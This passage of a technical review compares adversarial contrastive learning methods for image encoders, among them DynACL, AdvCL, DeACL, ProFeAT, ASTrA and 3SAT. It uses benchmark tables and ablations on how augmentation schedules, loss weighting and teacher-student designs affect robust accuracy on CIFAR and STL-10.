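| AdvCL | 37.46 | 15.45 | 45.26 | 73.23 | 37.58 | 72.11 |
| DynACL | 45.04 | 19.25 | 46.59 | 77.41 | 45.73 | 69.67 |
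| DynACL++ | 46.46 | 20.05 | 47.21 | 79.81 | 52.26 | 70.93 |

DynACL is more robust than ACL on all three datasets, by 7.4 points on CIFAR-10, 3.6 on CIFAR-100 and 13.4 on STL-10. It is also more robust on CIFAR-10 than the original AdvCL, which scored 42.57% using ImageNet. The extra robustness comes with a drop of between one and two points in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Post-processing recovers all of it on CIFAR-10 and almost all of it on STL-10.

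Luo and colleagues describe DynACL++ as the first label-free method to beat its supervised counterpart. On CIFAR-10, it leads by only 0.23 points in robust accuracy, and its standard accuracy is 4.5 points lower. Their supervised baseline is also fairly weak, since Li and Spratling got 50.74% from a ResNet-18 by tuning the augmentation. On CIFAR-100, DynACL++ is still more than three points behind supervised training. It has a large lead on STL-10, probably because the supervised network has only 5,000 labelled images to train on.

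Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, retested the trained encoders that Luo and colleagues had published, training each classifier three times. DynACL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.05%, almost exactly as reported, but its standard accuracy was 75.39% (standard deviation 0.05), two points below the published figure. The cause is unclear. With the new figures for both methods, DynACL's standard accuracy is 2.9 points below ACL's, rather than 1.9.

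### What remains after fine-tuning

Adversarial full fine-tuning shrinks DynACL's advantage on CIFAR-10 to about a point.

| Pretraining | Linear probing (%) | Adversarial linear probing (%) | Adversarial full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.62 | 40.91 | 49.46 |
| DynACL | 45.04 | 45.72 | 50.54 |
| DynACL++ | 46.46 | 47.95 | 50.31 |

DynACL's lead over ACL shrinks from 7.4 points before the labelled stage to 1.1 after it, because that stage supplies most of the final robustness. Annealing therefore adds about a point for someone who has all the labels and the compute for adversarial fine-tuning. It matters much more to someone who wants to freeze the encoder and train classifiers on top that need little compute.

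Even the 1.1 points may not be entirely due to pretraining. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned DynACL and DynACL++, they computed the attacks slightly differently than for the other methods, passing the clean images through the clean stream's normalisation layers. They don't report results for ACL with the same change.

The results change when the pretraining and test datasets differ. Xu and colleagues pretrained on one dataset, then trained either the classifier alone or the whole network on another. The table lists robust accuracy for ACL first, then DynACL.

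| Pretrained on → tested on | Linear probing (%) | Adversarial full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 37.39 / 45.05 | 49.42 / 50.52 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-100 | 15.78 / 19.31 | 24.16 / 24.70 |
| STL-10 → STL-10 | 35.80 / 46.49 | 43.21 / 45.64 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 9.98 / 11.01 | 22.67 / 24.17 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 25.41 / 28.52 | 32.66 / 35.25 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 18.72 / 25.23 | 44.07 / 47.40 |
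| CIFAR-100 → STL-10 | 21.77 / 23.17 | 28.76 / 31.17 |

When DynACL is fully fine-tuned on a dataset it wasn't pretrained on, it keeps a lead of 1.5 to 3.3 points. That is more than it keeps on either CIFAR dataset when pretraining and testing use the same one. In two of the four transfers, the lead is larger after fine-tuning than before. So fine-tuning doesn't always erase the effect of pretraining.

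Scarce labels have a similar effect. With 10% of CIFAR-10's labels, Luo and colleagues measured 48.56% robust accuracy for DynACL++ and 45.47% for ACL. With 1% of the labels, the scores were 46.95% and 45.65%.

Post-processing is less dependable. It adds 1.4 points under linear probing on CIFAR-10 but slightly lowers the score after full fine-tuning. On STL-10, Xu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning gave 41.84% with post-processing (DynACL++) and 45.64% without it (DynACL). Pseudo-labels may tie the encoder to a grouping of the images that fine-tuning on the real labels then has to undo.

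### Does weak augmentation late in training cause overfitting?

Strong augmentation normally keeps a network from overfitting its training images, but DynACL removes that protection as training finishes. Luo and colleagues therefore extended pretraining to 2,000 epochs to check for robust overfitting. DynACL's robust accuracy kept rising to the end, while supervised adversarial training began to overfit after about 100 epochs and eventually lost 12 points.

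Plain ACL also showed no robust overfitting over 1,000 epochs, so its absence can't be credited to annealing. *ASTrA* (Chhipa, Vashishtha et al., 2025) later ran ACL for 2,000 epochs. After full fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 49.61%, slightly above the 49.27% the paper lists for the usual training length, but standard accuracy fell from 82.19% to 76.29%. The 2,000-epoch DynACL result does show that lowering the augmentation strength didn't bring robust overfitting back.

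Xu and colleagues suspect a different kind of overfitting. They tested the encoders on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 types of ordinary damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at several severities.

| Test images, linear probing | ACL (%) | DynACL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 78.27 | 75.39 |
| Severity 1 | 76.57 | 73.92 |
| Severity 3 | 71.78 | 69.01 |
| Severity 5 | 62.78 | 62.51 |

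DynACL scores lower than ACL at every severity of image damage. Xu and colleagues conjecture that weak augmentation late in training makes DynACL fit the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs too closely. But DynACL is also 2.9 points behind on undamaged images, and it loses less accuracy to damage, which is hard to reconcile with the conjecture. From undamaged images to severity 5, the highest level, accuracy falls by 15.5 points for ACL and 12.9 for DynACL, narrowing the gap to 0.3 points.

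The transfer results better support the idea that DynACL's features are more specialised. When the encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 was transferred to CIFAR-100 with linear probing, standard accuracy was 32.61% for ACL and 27.66% for DynACL. On STL-10 it was 56.53% for ACL and 52.45% for DynACL. Both gaps are wider than the one on CIFAR-10 itself, as we would expect from more specialised features. Encoders pretrained on CIFAR-100 don't show this pattern. DynACL scores 1.8 points lower than ACL on CIFAR-10 but 1.4 points higher on STL-10.

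### Training time

Annealing adds almost no training time, because it only changes the settings of augmentations that ACL already applies. On a single RTX 3090 graphics card, pretraining took 32.7 hours for ACL, 29.4 for DynACL, 30.3 for DynACL++ and 105 for AdvCL. Luo and colleagues attribute DynACL's slightly shorter time than ACL's to the stop-gradient, which removes part of the computation in each update.

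### How much of the gain comes from annealing?

In Luo and colleagues' ablation, which adds the parts of a method separately to see what each contributes, the row labeled "annealing" is the complete DynACL method. The 7.42 points they credit to annealing therefore also include any effects of the changing loss weights, the momentum encoder and the stop-gradient. Their other experiments partly separate these effects. The table lists the relevant CIFAR-10 runs, all with linear probing.

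| Pretraining | Post-processing | Robust accuracy (%) | Standard accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | No | 37.62 | 79.32 |
| Annealing and reweighting | No | 44.92 | 75.76 |
| The same, with stop-gradient | No | 45.02 | 75.00 |
| The same, with stop-gradient and momentum encoder (DynACL) | No | 45.04 | 77.41 |
| ACL | Yes | 43.24 | 77.40 |
| "Constant" schedule | Yes | 40.76 | 70.83 |
| Annealing without reweighting (λ = 0) | Yes | 44.81 | 77.83 |
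| Annealing and reweighting (DynACL++) | Yes | 46.46 | 79.81 |

The techniques borrowed from BYOL together add only 0.12 points of robustness, though the momentum encoder also raises standard accuracy by 2.4 points. Annealing and reweighting therefore account for about 7.3 points of robustness between them. Their separate contributions can't be determined, because no reported run without post-processing uses only one of the two.

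The run at $\lambda = 0$ helps separate the effects of weaker augmentation and reweighting, because it lowers the augmentation strength but keeps the two losses at equal weight throughout. With post-processing, its robust accuracy is 1.57 points higher than ACL's, and restoring the reweighting adds another 1.65. By this measure, slightly less than half of the improvement comes from weaker augmentation and the rest from giving more weight to the loss on attacked views. The 1.57-point gain may also reflect the momentum encoder and the stop-gradient, which the $\lambda = 0$ run presumably includes, but these made little difference to robustness elsewhere.

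Annealing probably adds more than 1.57 points to an encoder without post-processing. That figure was measured after post-processing, which seems to supply much of the same benefit as annealing, since it adds 5.6 points to ACL but only 1.4 to DynACL.

Annealing without reweighting gains 1.57 points of robust accuracy over ACL with post-processing, but 4.05 over the run with a "constant" schedule, which scored 40.76%. A constant schedule at $s = 1$ should be nearly the same as ACL with post-processing, since the formula for $w$ then gives equal loss weights. Yet the two runs differ by 2.5 points in robust accuracy and 6.6 in standard accuracy. Luo and colleagues don't state which constant strength they used or what happened to the loss weights. A weak fixed strength would explain the constant run's unusually low standard accuracy. If so, the 4.05-point gain is over a poor fixed setting and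 would probably be smaller over the best one.

The obvious missing experiment is ACL at full augmentation strength with only the loss weights changing. If that run recovered most of the 7.3 points, DynACL would be mainly a method for reweighting losses. If it recovered little, either augmentation would matter most or the two changes would work only together.

ACL with strength fixed at a medium $s = 0.5$ reached 41.79%, while DynACL without the BYOL techniques reached 44.92%. DynACL's strength averages 0.525 over its twenty stages, so both encoders were trained with about the same amount of augmentation overall. The three-point difference must come from the changing strength, the reweighting or both. If reweighting adds about as much here as it did after post-processing, changing the strength gains perhaps one and a half points over keeping it fixed. This is a rough estimate, since nobody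 has run the comparison directly.

### Why would less weight on clean images raise clean accuracy?

Luo and colleagues tried five values of the reweighting rate, all with post-processing.

| Reweighting rate λ | Clean loss weight in the last stage | Robust accuracy (%) | Standard accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 44.81 | 77.83 |
| 1/3 | 0.68 | 45.63 | 79.55 |
| 1/2 | 0.53 | 46.23 | 79.85 |
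| 2/3 | 0.37 | 46.46 | 79.81 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 46.01 | 80.46 |

The highest standard accuracy came from the run in which the clean loss had almost no weight by the end of training. At test time, the network uses the adversarial stream's normalisation layers even on unperturbed images, so the clean loss improves the tested network only through the convolutional weights that the streams share. Reducing the clean stream's influence on those weights late in training may make them work better for the adversarial stream.

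The clean loss is still useful early in training, when the encoder learns to group images under strong augmentation. A schedule keeps its influence at the start and removes it later. But because $w$ depends on $s$, every run with reweighting changed the loss weights and the augmentation strength together, and the best timing may differ between them.

### Does the shape of the schedule matter?

To find out whether a gradual decline works better than a few large steps, Luo and colleagues varied the length of each stage.

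| Epochs per stage K | Strength in the last stage | Robust accuracy (%) | Standard accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 45.77 | 80.26 |
| 25 | 0.025 | 45.99 | 79.62 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 46.46 | 79.81 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 45.79 | 79.79 |

All four schedules are within 0.7 points of each other, so the method doesn't depend on a carefully chosen stage length. Luo and colleagues suggest that changing the strength too often prevents the network from settling on any one distribution of images. That seems doubtful at $K = 1$, where each change is only a thousandth of the scale and the views in successive epochs are practically the same. Each setting appears to be a single pretraining run, so part of the spread may be chance.

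They also tested whether the weakest stages are necessary by lowering the strength normally until it reached 0.3 at epoch 700, then holding it there. Robust accuracy was 45.89%, compared with 46.46% for the full schedule, and standard accuracy was slightly higher at 80.14%. Most of the benefit therefore remains without the last 300 epochs of annealing.

Some of the lost 0.57 points could come from the loss weights, which also stopped changing at epoch 700 if they followed their usual formula. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, falls along a cosine curve. On a pure cosine curve that ends at zero, only about 4% of the summed learning rate lies after epoch 700, so the encoder probably changes little in that period whatever images it trains on. The test therefore doesn't measure how useful very weak augmentation would be while the network is still learning quickly.

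The same overlap affects DynACL as a whole, because weak augmentation always coincides with small training steps. Luo and colleagues don't report a schedule that runs from weak to strong augmentation, which would most directly test whether the order matters. The annealing results also don't show why strong augmentation hurts, because lowering $s$ both makes training images more like test images and makes the matching task easier.

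They also found that the loss surface is flatter around DynACL++'s weights than around ACL's, which often goes with better robustness on new images. But DynACL++ had 25 extra epochs of TRADES training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether annealing flattened the surface.

### Which later methods keep the schedule?

Several later methods adopt DynACL's schedule without changing it. DynACL-AIR, from Xu and colleagues, adds a penalty on differences between views and keeps both the augmentation schedule and the loss weights. Xu and colleagues also pretrained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 256 by 256 pixels. Their DynACL baseline reached 57.15% robust accuracy there with a ResNet-18 and 58.98% with a ResNet-50. The schedule can therefore work on larger photographs, but they did not run plain ACL on Imagenette, so these scores don't measure how much it helps.

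The same team shortened DynACL's training time in *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They train on the whole dataset for the first 100 epochs, then on a subset of 5%, 10% or 20% of it, choosing a new subset every 20 epochs. The selection needs no labels and favours batches whose training updates should most reduce how much attacks change the encoder's representations.

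This made DynACL about four times faster, and with the 20% subset, robust accuracy on new datasets stayed close to that of full training. Random subsets of the same size did consistently worse. The encoder trains on every photograph during the 100 full epochs, which coincide with DynACL's two strongest augmentation stages ($s = 1$ and $s = 0.95$), and on only a selection as the augmentation weakens further.

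*3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2025) schedules only the loss. The photographs it attacks are always unaugmented, and it uses strong augmentation only for a separate clean loss, so there is no augmentation strength to anneal. The weight of the adversarial loss rises linearly from 0 to 1, on some datasets after an initial period without attacks. Training collapsed when the adversarial loss had full weight from the start, because an image and its attacked copy are so alike that the encoder could match them without learning anything useful. Changing the balance of the losses over time can therefore matter even when the augmentation is not annealed.

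### ASTrA adapts the attack

ASTrA keeps ACL's two streams and standard contrastive augmentations but varies the attack. It adds a second network, the strategy network, which sets the perturbation budget (3/255 to 15/255), PGD step size (1 to 6), and number of steps (3 to 14) for each image. ACL uses a budget of 8/255 and five steps for every image.

Because the strategy network's choices are discrete, Chhipa and colleagues train it with REINFORCE instead of ordinary gradient descent. REINFORCE is a reinforcement-learning rule that makes a choice more likely if it led to a high reward. The reward is the encoder's contrastive loss on attacked views minus its loss on clean views, so more damaging attacks get higher rewards. The encoder trains on the resulting attacks with ACL's two losses and a third that matches each clean view to its own attacked copy. The strategy network's choices cover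 the whole range of settings early in training, but later it mostly chooses budgets of 7, 11 and 13 (out of 255).

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, combining results from Chhipa and colleagues with those of Luo and colleagues.

| Pretraining | Linear probing, robust (%) | Linear probing, standard (%) | Adversarial linear probing, robust (%) | Adversarial full fine-tuning, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
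| DynACL | 45.04 | 77.41 | 45.72 | 50.54 |
| DynACL++ | 46.46 | 79.81 | 47.95 | 50.31 |
| ASTrA | 46.40 | 80.54 | 46.54 | 50.84 |
| ASTrA, 2,000 epochs | 46.92 | 80.46 | 46.90 | 51.20 |

ASTrA uses neither annealing nor pseudo-labels, yet it matches DynACL++ under linear probing and has slightly higher standard accuracy. Under adversarial linear probing, DynACL++ outperforms even the longer ASTrA run. With linear probing, ASTrA is also more robust than DynACL on the other datasets, with robust accuracy of 21.34% on CIFAR-100 and 47.62% on STL-10. Its standard accuracy on STL-10 is 78.00%, more than eight points higher than DynACL's.

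If ASTrA's augmentation is as strong as ACL's, then strong augmentation alone doesn't limit a label-free encoder to ACL's 37.62%, and other changes to training can recover as much robustness as weakening the augmentation does. This fits the view that strong augmentation makes ACL's fixed training attack too small a part of the task, but ASTrA changes too much at once to confirm it. ASTrA also uses a larger projection head than ACL and the third loss, and many of its attacks exceed the test budget.

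In one ablation, Chhipa and colleagues reduced the strategy network's choice of budgets from every whole number between 3 and 15 to only the odd ones. Robust accuracy fell from 46.40% to 40.18%, even though the odd numbers include 7, 11 and 13, the budgets that the full version ends up preferring. The network seldom used the missing budgets late in training, so their removal doesn't easily explain a six-point loss. The variety of attacks early in training may matter more than the final choice, or results may vary a lot between runs.

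Varying the attack budget by a hand-written rule had little effect. Choosing each image's budget at random gave 38.21%, and changing it on a fixed schedule gave 38.40%, compared with 37.65% for ACL in the same test. By contrast, a simple hand-written schedule for augmentation accompanied a gain of more than seven points.

Chhipa and colleagues also added the learned attacks to DynACL. After full fine-tuning, the combination reached 51.92% robust accuracy, 1.38 points above DynACL and 1.08 above ASTrA. Annealing therefore still seems to help when the attacks are learned. They report the combination only after full fine-tuning, which tends to shrink differences between encoders, so its advantage could be larger under linear probing.

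The strategy network adds less than three hours to ACL's 20.5 hours of pretraining on an H100 graphics card. Results are much weaker on larger photo datasets. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, ASTrA reached 11.21% robust accuracy after full fine-tuning, and ACL reached 9.24%. Chhipa and colleagues did not test DynACL on ImageNet-100.

### Could the network set its own augmentation strength?

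DynACL's schedule depends only on the epoch number, so it weakens the augmentation at the same pace whether or not the encoder has learned to group the images. An alternative is to adjust the strength in response to how training is going, which researchers have done for ordinary training.

Zhang, Zhu and Yu (2023), in *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Contrastive Learning*, introduced such a method, AdDA, for contrastive learning without attacks. It divides the training images into groups that differ in how often they receive one augmentation, such as blur or colour jitter. After each epoch, it measures how accurately the encoder matches views in each group. The share of images that group $i$ gets in the next epoch is

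$$p_i = \frac{\exp\big(u\,(1 - \mathrm{Acc}_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(u\,(1 - \mathrm{Acc}_j)\big)}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_i$ is the matching accuracy and $u$ controls how sharply the shares respond. Settings that the encoder finds hard get more images.

On ImageNet-100, AdDA raised linear-probing accuracy from 77.5% to 78.61% when it adjusted the frequency of blur. Adjusting colour jitter raised it to 77.99%, but fixing the jitter probability at 0.7 instead of the usual 0.8 gave 77.78%. Most of the improvement for jitter therefore came from a better fixed setting, and adaptation added about 0.2 points.

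AdDA's rule would be risky in adversarial training. It shifts training towards augmentations that are difficult for the encoder, so it could keep augmentation strong in the late stages, when DynACL makes it weak. An adversarial version would need a different signal, such as the encoder's robustness to attacks on mildly augmented held-out images. It could then reduce the strength once stronger views stopped improving the representations.

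In ordinary network training, *AdaAugment* (2024) uses a policy network to set the augmentation strength separately for each image, based on feedback from the network being trained. ASTrA's strategy network has a similar role in adversarial contrastive learning, but it controls the attack and leaves augmentation fixed. Neither AdDA nor ASTrA tests a learned augmentation schedule under attack, and the methods that build on DynACL still use its hand-written schedule.

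## Can the two demands be separated instead of scheduled?

DynACL gives every image in a batch the same augmentation and weakens it over time. Another option is to reserve strong augmentation for learning which images belong together, and to attack images that look more like the test set. AdvCL and 3SAT attack the original photographs while matching strongly augmented clean views. DeACL finishes contrastive training before any attacks begin. ProFeAT also trains in two stages, but it strongly augments the attacked images and becomes more robust as a result, so the kind of augmentation matters as well as where it is used.

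### AdvCL attacks the original photograph

AdvCL comes from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* They pointed out that contrastive learning treats a small piece of an image as equivalent to the whole, whereas an attacker at test time perturbs the whole image. They therefore kept two strongly augmented clean views, $\tau_1(x)$ and $\tau_2(x)$, and added the attacked original as a third view:

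$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(\tau_1(x),\, \tau_2(x),\, x+\delta\big)$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{CL}}$ is a contrastive loss in which all views of a photograph are positives for one another. The attacker pushes the whole photograph's representation away from those of its crops, and training pulls it back toward them.

A fourth view contains only the image's high-frequency component, meaning its edges and fine texture. AdvCL also trains the encoder to predict pseudo-labels under attack. It uses separate batch normalisation layers for clean images and for each of the two kinds of attack.

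Fan and colleagues varied the views on CIFAR-10 and tested each encoder with linear probing.

| Views in the contrastive loss | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attacked crop, one clean crop | 77.07 | 42.12 |
| Two attacked crops | 73.12 | 42.48 |
| Two attacked crops, two clean crops | 74.22 | 43.51 |
| Attacked original, two clean crops | 80.17 | 50.19 |
| The same, plus the high-frequency view | 80.85 | 50.45 |

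Replacing the attacked crops with the attacked original raised robust accuracy by 6.7 points and standard accuracy by 6. The high-frequency view added only 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. In a separate test, removing the pseudo-labels lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points and standard accuracy by 3.1. Most of AdvCL's robustness gain therefore seems to come from the choice of image to attack.

These scores come from PGD attacks, which overstate AdvCL's advantage. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, the complete method leads ACL by 7.6 points under PGD but by only 3.4 under AutoAttack (42.57% against 39.13%). They didn't repeat the comparison of views with AutoAttack, so the 6.7-point gain could also be smaller under that attack.

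When Luo and colleagues later tested AdvCL on CIFAR-10, it was no more robust than ACL. They took pseudo-labels from a network trained on CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because the same change lowered Fan and colleagues' accuracy under PGD by only 0.35 points. Luo and colleagues' encoder also scored seven points lower on clean images than Fan and colleagues' did, which suggests that something else in the training differed.

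### DeACL trains a teacher first

AdvCL still learns to group images and to resist attacks at the same time, whereas DeACL (Zhang et al., 2022) learns to group images first. It trains an ordinary SimCLR encoder, the teacher, for 1,000 epochs with strong augmentation and no attacks. It then freezes the teacher and uses the teacher's representation $z$ of each image as the target for a second encoder, the student, which learns to resist attacks.

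The student $f$ trains on mildly augmented images with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\cos\big(f(x), z\big) - \lambda \cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)$$

where $\cos$ is cosine similarity and $\lambda = 2$ sets the weight of stability under attack relative to agreement with the teacher. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that moves the student's output furthest from the teacher's target.

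The teacher's target takes the place of a label. It already reflects what the teacher learned from strong augmentation about which images are alike, so the student doesn't have to match a wheel with a car. The student can instead use the flip and pad-and-crop of supervised adversarial training. In Zhang and colleagues' ablation, training the student with contrastive augmentation removed most of its robustness.

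Separation also saves time. Zhang and colleagues reason that contrastive learning needs perhaps ten times as many epochs as supervised learning, and that attacks make each epoch perhaps seven times slower. Doing both together multiplies these factors, so training takes about 70 times as long as ordinary supervised training, compared with about 17 times as long when they are done in turn and the factors add. They measured 0.45 GPU-days for DeACL, 2.65 for ACL and 12.6 for AdvCL, though the DeACL figure may not be directly comparable if it leaves out the teacher's training.

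DeACL's robust accuracy depends a lot on the teacher. With the same second stage, a teacher trained with MoCo v2, another contrastive method, gave 46.29%, and one trained with Barlow Twins, which uses no negatives, gave 41.31%. ProFeAT reran DeACL with its own SimCLR teacher and got 48.15%, almost three points above the published score. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 80.05%.

After adversarial full fine-tuning, DeACL reached 50.39% and ACL 49.27%, a lead about the same size as DynACL's.

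### ProFeAT gives the student strong augmentation

*ProFeAT* starts from a weakness in DeACL, which gains little from a larger student model. On CIFAR-10, moving from a ResNet-18 to a WRN-34-10 raised DeACL's robust accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with four points for supervised adversarial training.

The ProFeAT paper attributes the problem to the student copying the teacher too closely. The teacher learned to match different views of the same photograph, which is not quite the same as recognising classes, and it is not robust itself. ProFeAT therefore adds a projection head, like the one in SimCLR, and compares teacher and student partly at the head's output, so the student's features before the head can differ more from the teacher's.

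In a CIFAR-100 test without attacks, the teacher scored 70.85%, and a student that copied its features directly scored 64.90%. With a projection head, the student scored 73.14%, even though its features had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 with the teacher's.

For the robust student, the same form of loss applies both to the encoder's features and to the head's output. Let $x_w$ be a mildly augmented version of a photograph and $x_s$ a strongly augmented one, and let $T$ and $S$ be the teacher's and student's outputs at one of these two places. The loss there is

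$$\mathcal{L} = -\cos\big(T(x_w), S(x_s)\big) - \beta \cos\big(S(x_s), S(x_s+\delta)\big)$$

with $\beta = 8$, and training minimises the average of the two losses. The teacher sees the mild version, while the student sees the strong one, both clean and attacked. The attack combines two aims. It pushes the student's projected output away from the teacher's, and the student's features away from their clean values.

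The projection head and the features each need both the teacher-matching term and the stability term. ProFeAT reports a robust accuracy of 1.38% with only the teacher-matching term at the head and only the stability term at the features. Raising $\beta$ to increase robustness made the representations collapse.

The team added the method's parts to DeACL separately and together, using CIFAR-100, a WRN-34-10 and the GAMA attack.

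| Projection head | Strong student augmentation | New attack | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No (DeACL) | 52.90 | 24.66 |
| No | Yes | No | 52.83 | 27.13 |
| Yes | No | No | 57.66 | 25.04 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 62.01 | 26.89 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 56.57 | 25.29 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes (ProFeAT) | 61.05 | 27.41 |

Changing only the augmentation left standard accuracy unchanged and raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points, which is nine tenths of ProFeAT's total gain in robustness over DeACL. The projection head mainly improves standard accuracy, and improves it more when the student also gets strong augmentation.

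This is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that strong augmentation harms robustness. The attacker perturbs the strongly augmented images and training uses no labels, yet the student becomes more robust on unaugmented test images. A wider distribution gap doesn't have to lower robustness if the extra variety helps more than the gap hurts.

But ProFeAT's strong augmentation differs from DeACL's. ProFeAT uses AutoAugment followed by pad-and-crop, which keeps most of the picture in the frame. DeACL's strong setting enlarges small crops, as contrastive learning does, and it destroyed the student's robustness. Since AutoAugment changes colours a lot, this difference suggests that cropping does more harm than colour changes, which fits the weak effect of colour strength in BYORL. The comparison is not clean, because DeACL's test used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, and both a larger network and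 fewer images per class make strong augmentation more useful in supervised adversarial training.

### Does the teacher need the mild version?

ProFeAT uses strong augmentation for the student to make the attacks more varied, and mild augmentation for the teacher to keep the task manageable. The paper also tests other combinations with the rest of the method unchanged.

| Teacher's images | Student's images | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
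|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Mild, same version | 56.57 | 25.29 |
| AutoAugment | Mild | 57.28 | 26.14 |
| Mild | AutoAugment (ProFeAT) | 61.05 | 27.41 |
| AutoAugment | AutoAugment, same version | 60.76 | 27.21 |
| AutoAugment | AutoAugment, different version | 59.51 | 28.15 |

Giving the teacher and student the same AutoAugmented image works almost as well as the split, with differences of 0.2 and 0.3 points. Giving them two different AutoAugmented versions produces the highest robustness but lowers standard accuracy by 1.5 points. The benefit comes almost entirely from the student's strong augmentation, and separating the two adds very little.

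One likely reason is that the teacher was trained to be insensitive to augmentation. Its target for a photograph probably changes little between mildly and strongly augmented versions, so the student's task is much the same either way. A teacher more sensitive to augmentation might benefit more from mild images.

### Wider networks and transformers

The gap in robust accuracy between scheduling and separation grows on larger networks. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack with linear probing. The ResNet-18 scores for DynACL++ are previously published, and the rest come from the ProFeAT team's own runs.

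| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (%) | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 (%) | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 (%) | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (TRADES) | 47.60 | 51.59 | 23.14 | 25.72 |
| DynACL++ | 46.46 | 45.50 | 20.05 | 20.58 |
| DeACL | 48.15 | 48.85 | 21.91 | 23.82 |
| ProFeAT | 47.02 | 51.95 | 22.61 | 26.81 |

On CIFAR-10 with the WRN-34-10, ProFeAT is 6.45 points more robust than DynACL++, and its standard accuracy is higher (87.62% against 80.97%). DeACL closes about half of the robustness gap without strongly augmenting the student's inputs. The DynACL++ results come from the ProFeAT paper's own runs of the official code, whose settings may suit a ResNet-18 better than a network four times the size.

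With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ProFeAT is about one percentage point less robust than DeACL. This fits the finding from supervised training that small networks tolerate less augmentation, although the two methods also differ in their projection head and attack.

ProFeAT matches or beats the supervised baseline on the wide network, but that baseline is modest. Rebuffi and colleagues' supervised WRN-28-10 reached 57.50% on CIFAR-10 with CutMix and weight averaging, more than five points above ProFeAT.

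*ProFeAT* also tests a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Its teacher was pretrained on ImageNet, and the student was tested on CIFAR-100. ProFeAT again outperformed DeACL, with 21.52% robust accuracy against 17.49%, and 65.08% standard accuracy against 61.34%. But both transformers are less robust than the WRN-34-10s, despite having nearly twice as many parameters and a teacher trained on far more images.

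A fixed target may also make useful attacks easier to find. ProFeAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 26.23% with two PGD steps per training attack and 26.89% with five. BYORL, which has no fixed target, had almost no robustness when trained with five steps.

### 3SAT separates the tasks within one run

3SAT, from Fang and colleagues (2025), returns to AdvCL's idea of attacking the original photograph but drops most of its other parts. It needs no separate teacher and no negatives. For a photograph $x$ with strongly augmented views $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{x}^+$, training minimises

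$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\ell(\tilde{x}, \tilde{x}^+) + a(t)\,\ell(x, x+\delta)\,\big]$$

The first term involves no attack, and the second involves no augmentation. As in BYOL, $\ell$ in both terms is the squared distance between a prediction from the main encoder and the output of a momentum encoder, both scaled to length 1.

The adversarial weight depends on the epoch $t$:

$$a(t) = \max\Big(0, \frac{t-W}{T-W}\Big)$$

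$T$ is the total number of epochs (1,000), and $W$ is the number of warm-up epochs without adversarial training. Fang and colleagues set $W$ to 0 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and to 200 on CIFAR-100. Halfway through training, the weight is therefore 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.375 on CIFAR-100.

Gradually raising the weight of the adversarial loss prevents the collapse that occurs when the loss has full weight from the start. Fang and colleagues argue that the encoder must learn to tell images apart before it learns to ignore perturbations. The warm-up results on CIFAR-100 support this argument.

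| Warm-up epochs | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.06 | 24.96 |
| 200 | 57.89 | 28.04 |
| 400 | 57.87 | 29.01 |
| 600 | 59.08 | 28.86 |
| 800 | 60.68 | 27.14 |

Even 800 epochs of warm-up, which left only 200 for adversarial training, gave better results on both measures than no warm-up. An encoder that already represents images well can apparently become robust quite quickly, as DeACL's short second stage also suggests.

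### Why attacking augmented views failed

Fang and colleagues also tried attacking augmented views in 3SAT. The adversarial loss stayed high, which disrupted the rest of training and lowered even standard accuracy.

They conclude that augmented images make the adversarial task too hard. However, their test changed both the images and the pairing. They matched the original photograph to its own attacked copy, but matched the attacked view to a different view of the photograph, so the encoder had to overcome augmentation and attack together. Matching each strong view to its own attacked copy would show whether the images or the pairing caused the failure. ProFeAT's stability term pairs images this way, and it works with AutoAugment.

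Adversarial training on small crops can also work. In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, the adversarial version of EMP-SSL attacks 16 crops of each photograph, some only 9 by 9 pixels, and pulls each crop's representation towards the average of all 16. After 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, it reached 76.55% standard accuracy and 28.49% accuracy under PGD, compared with 72.86% and 16.81% for an adversarial SimCLR trained with two crops for 500 epochs.

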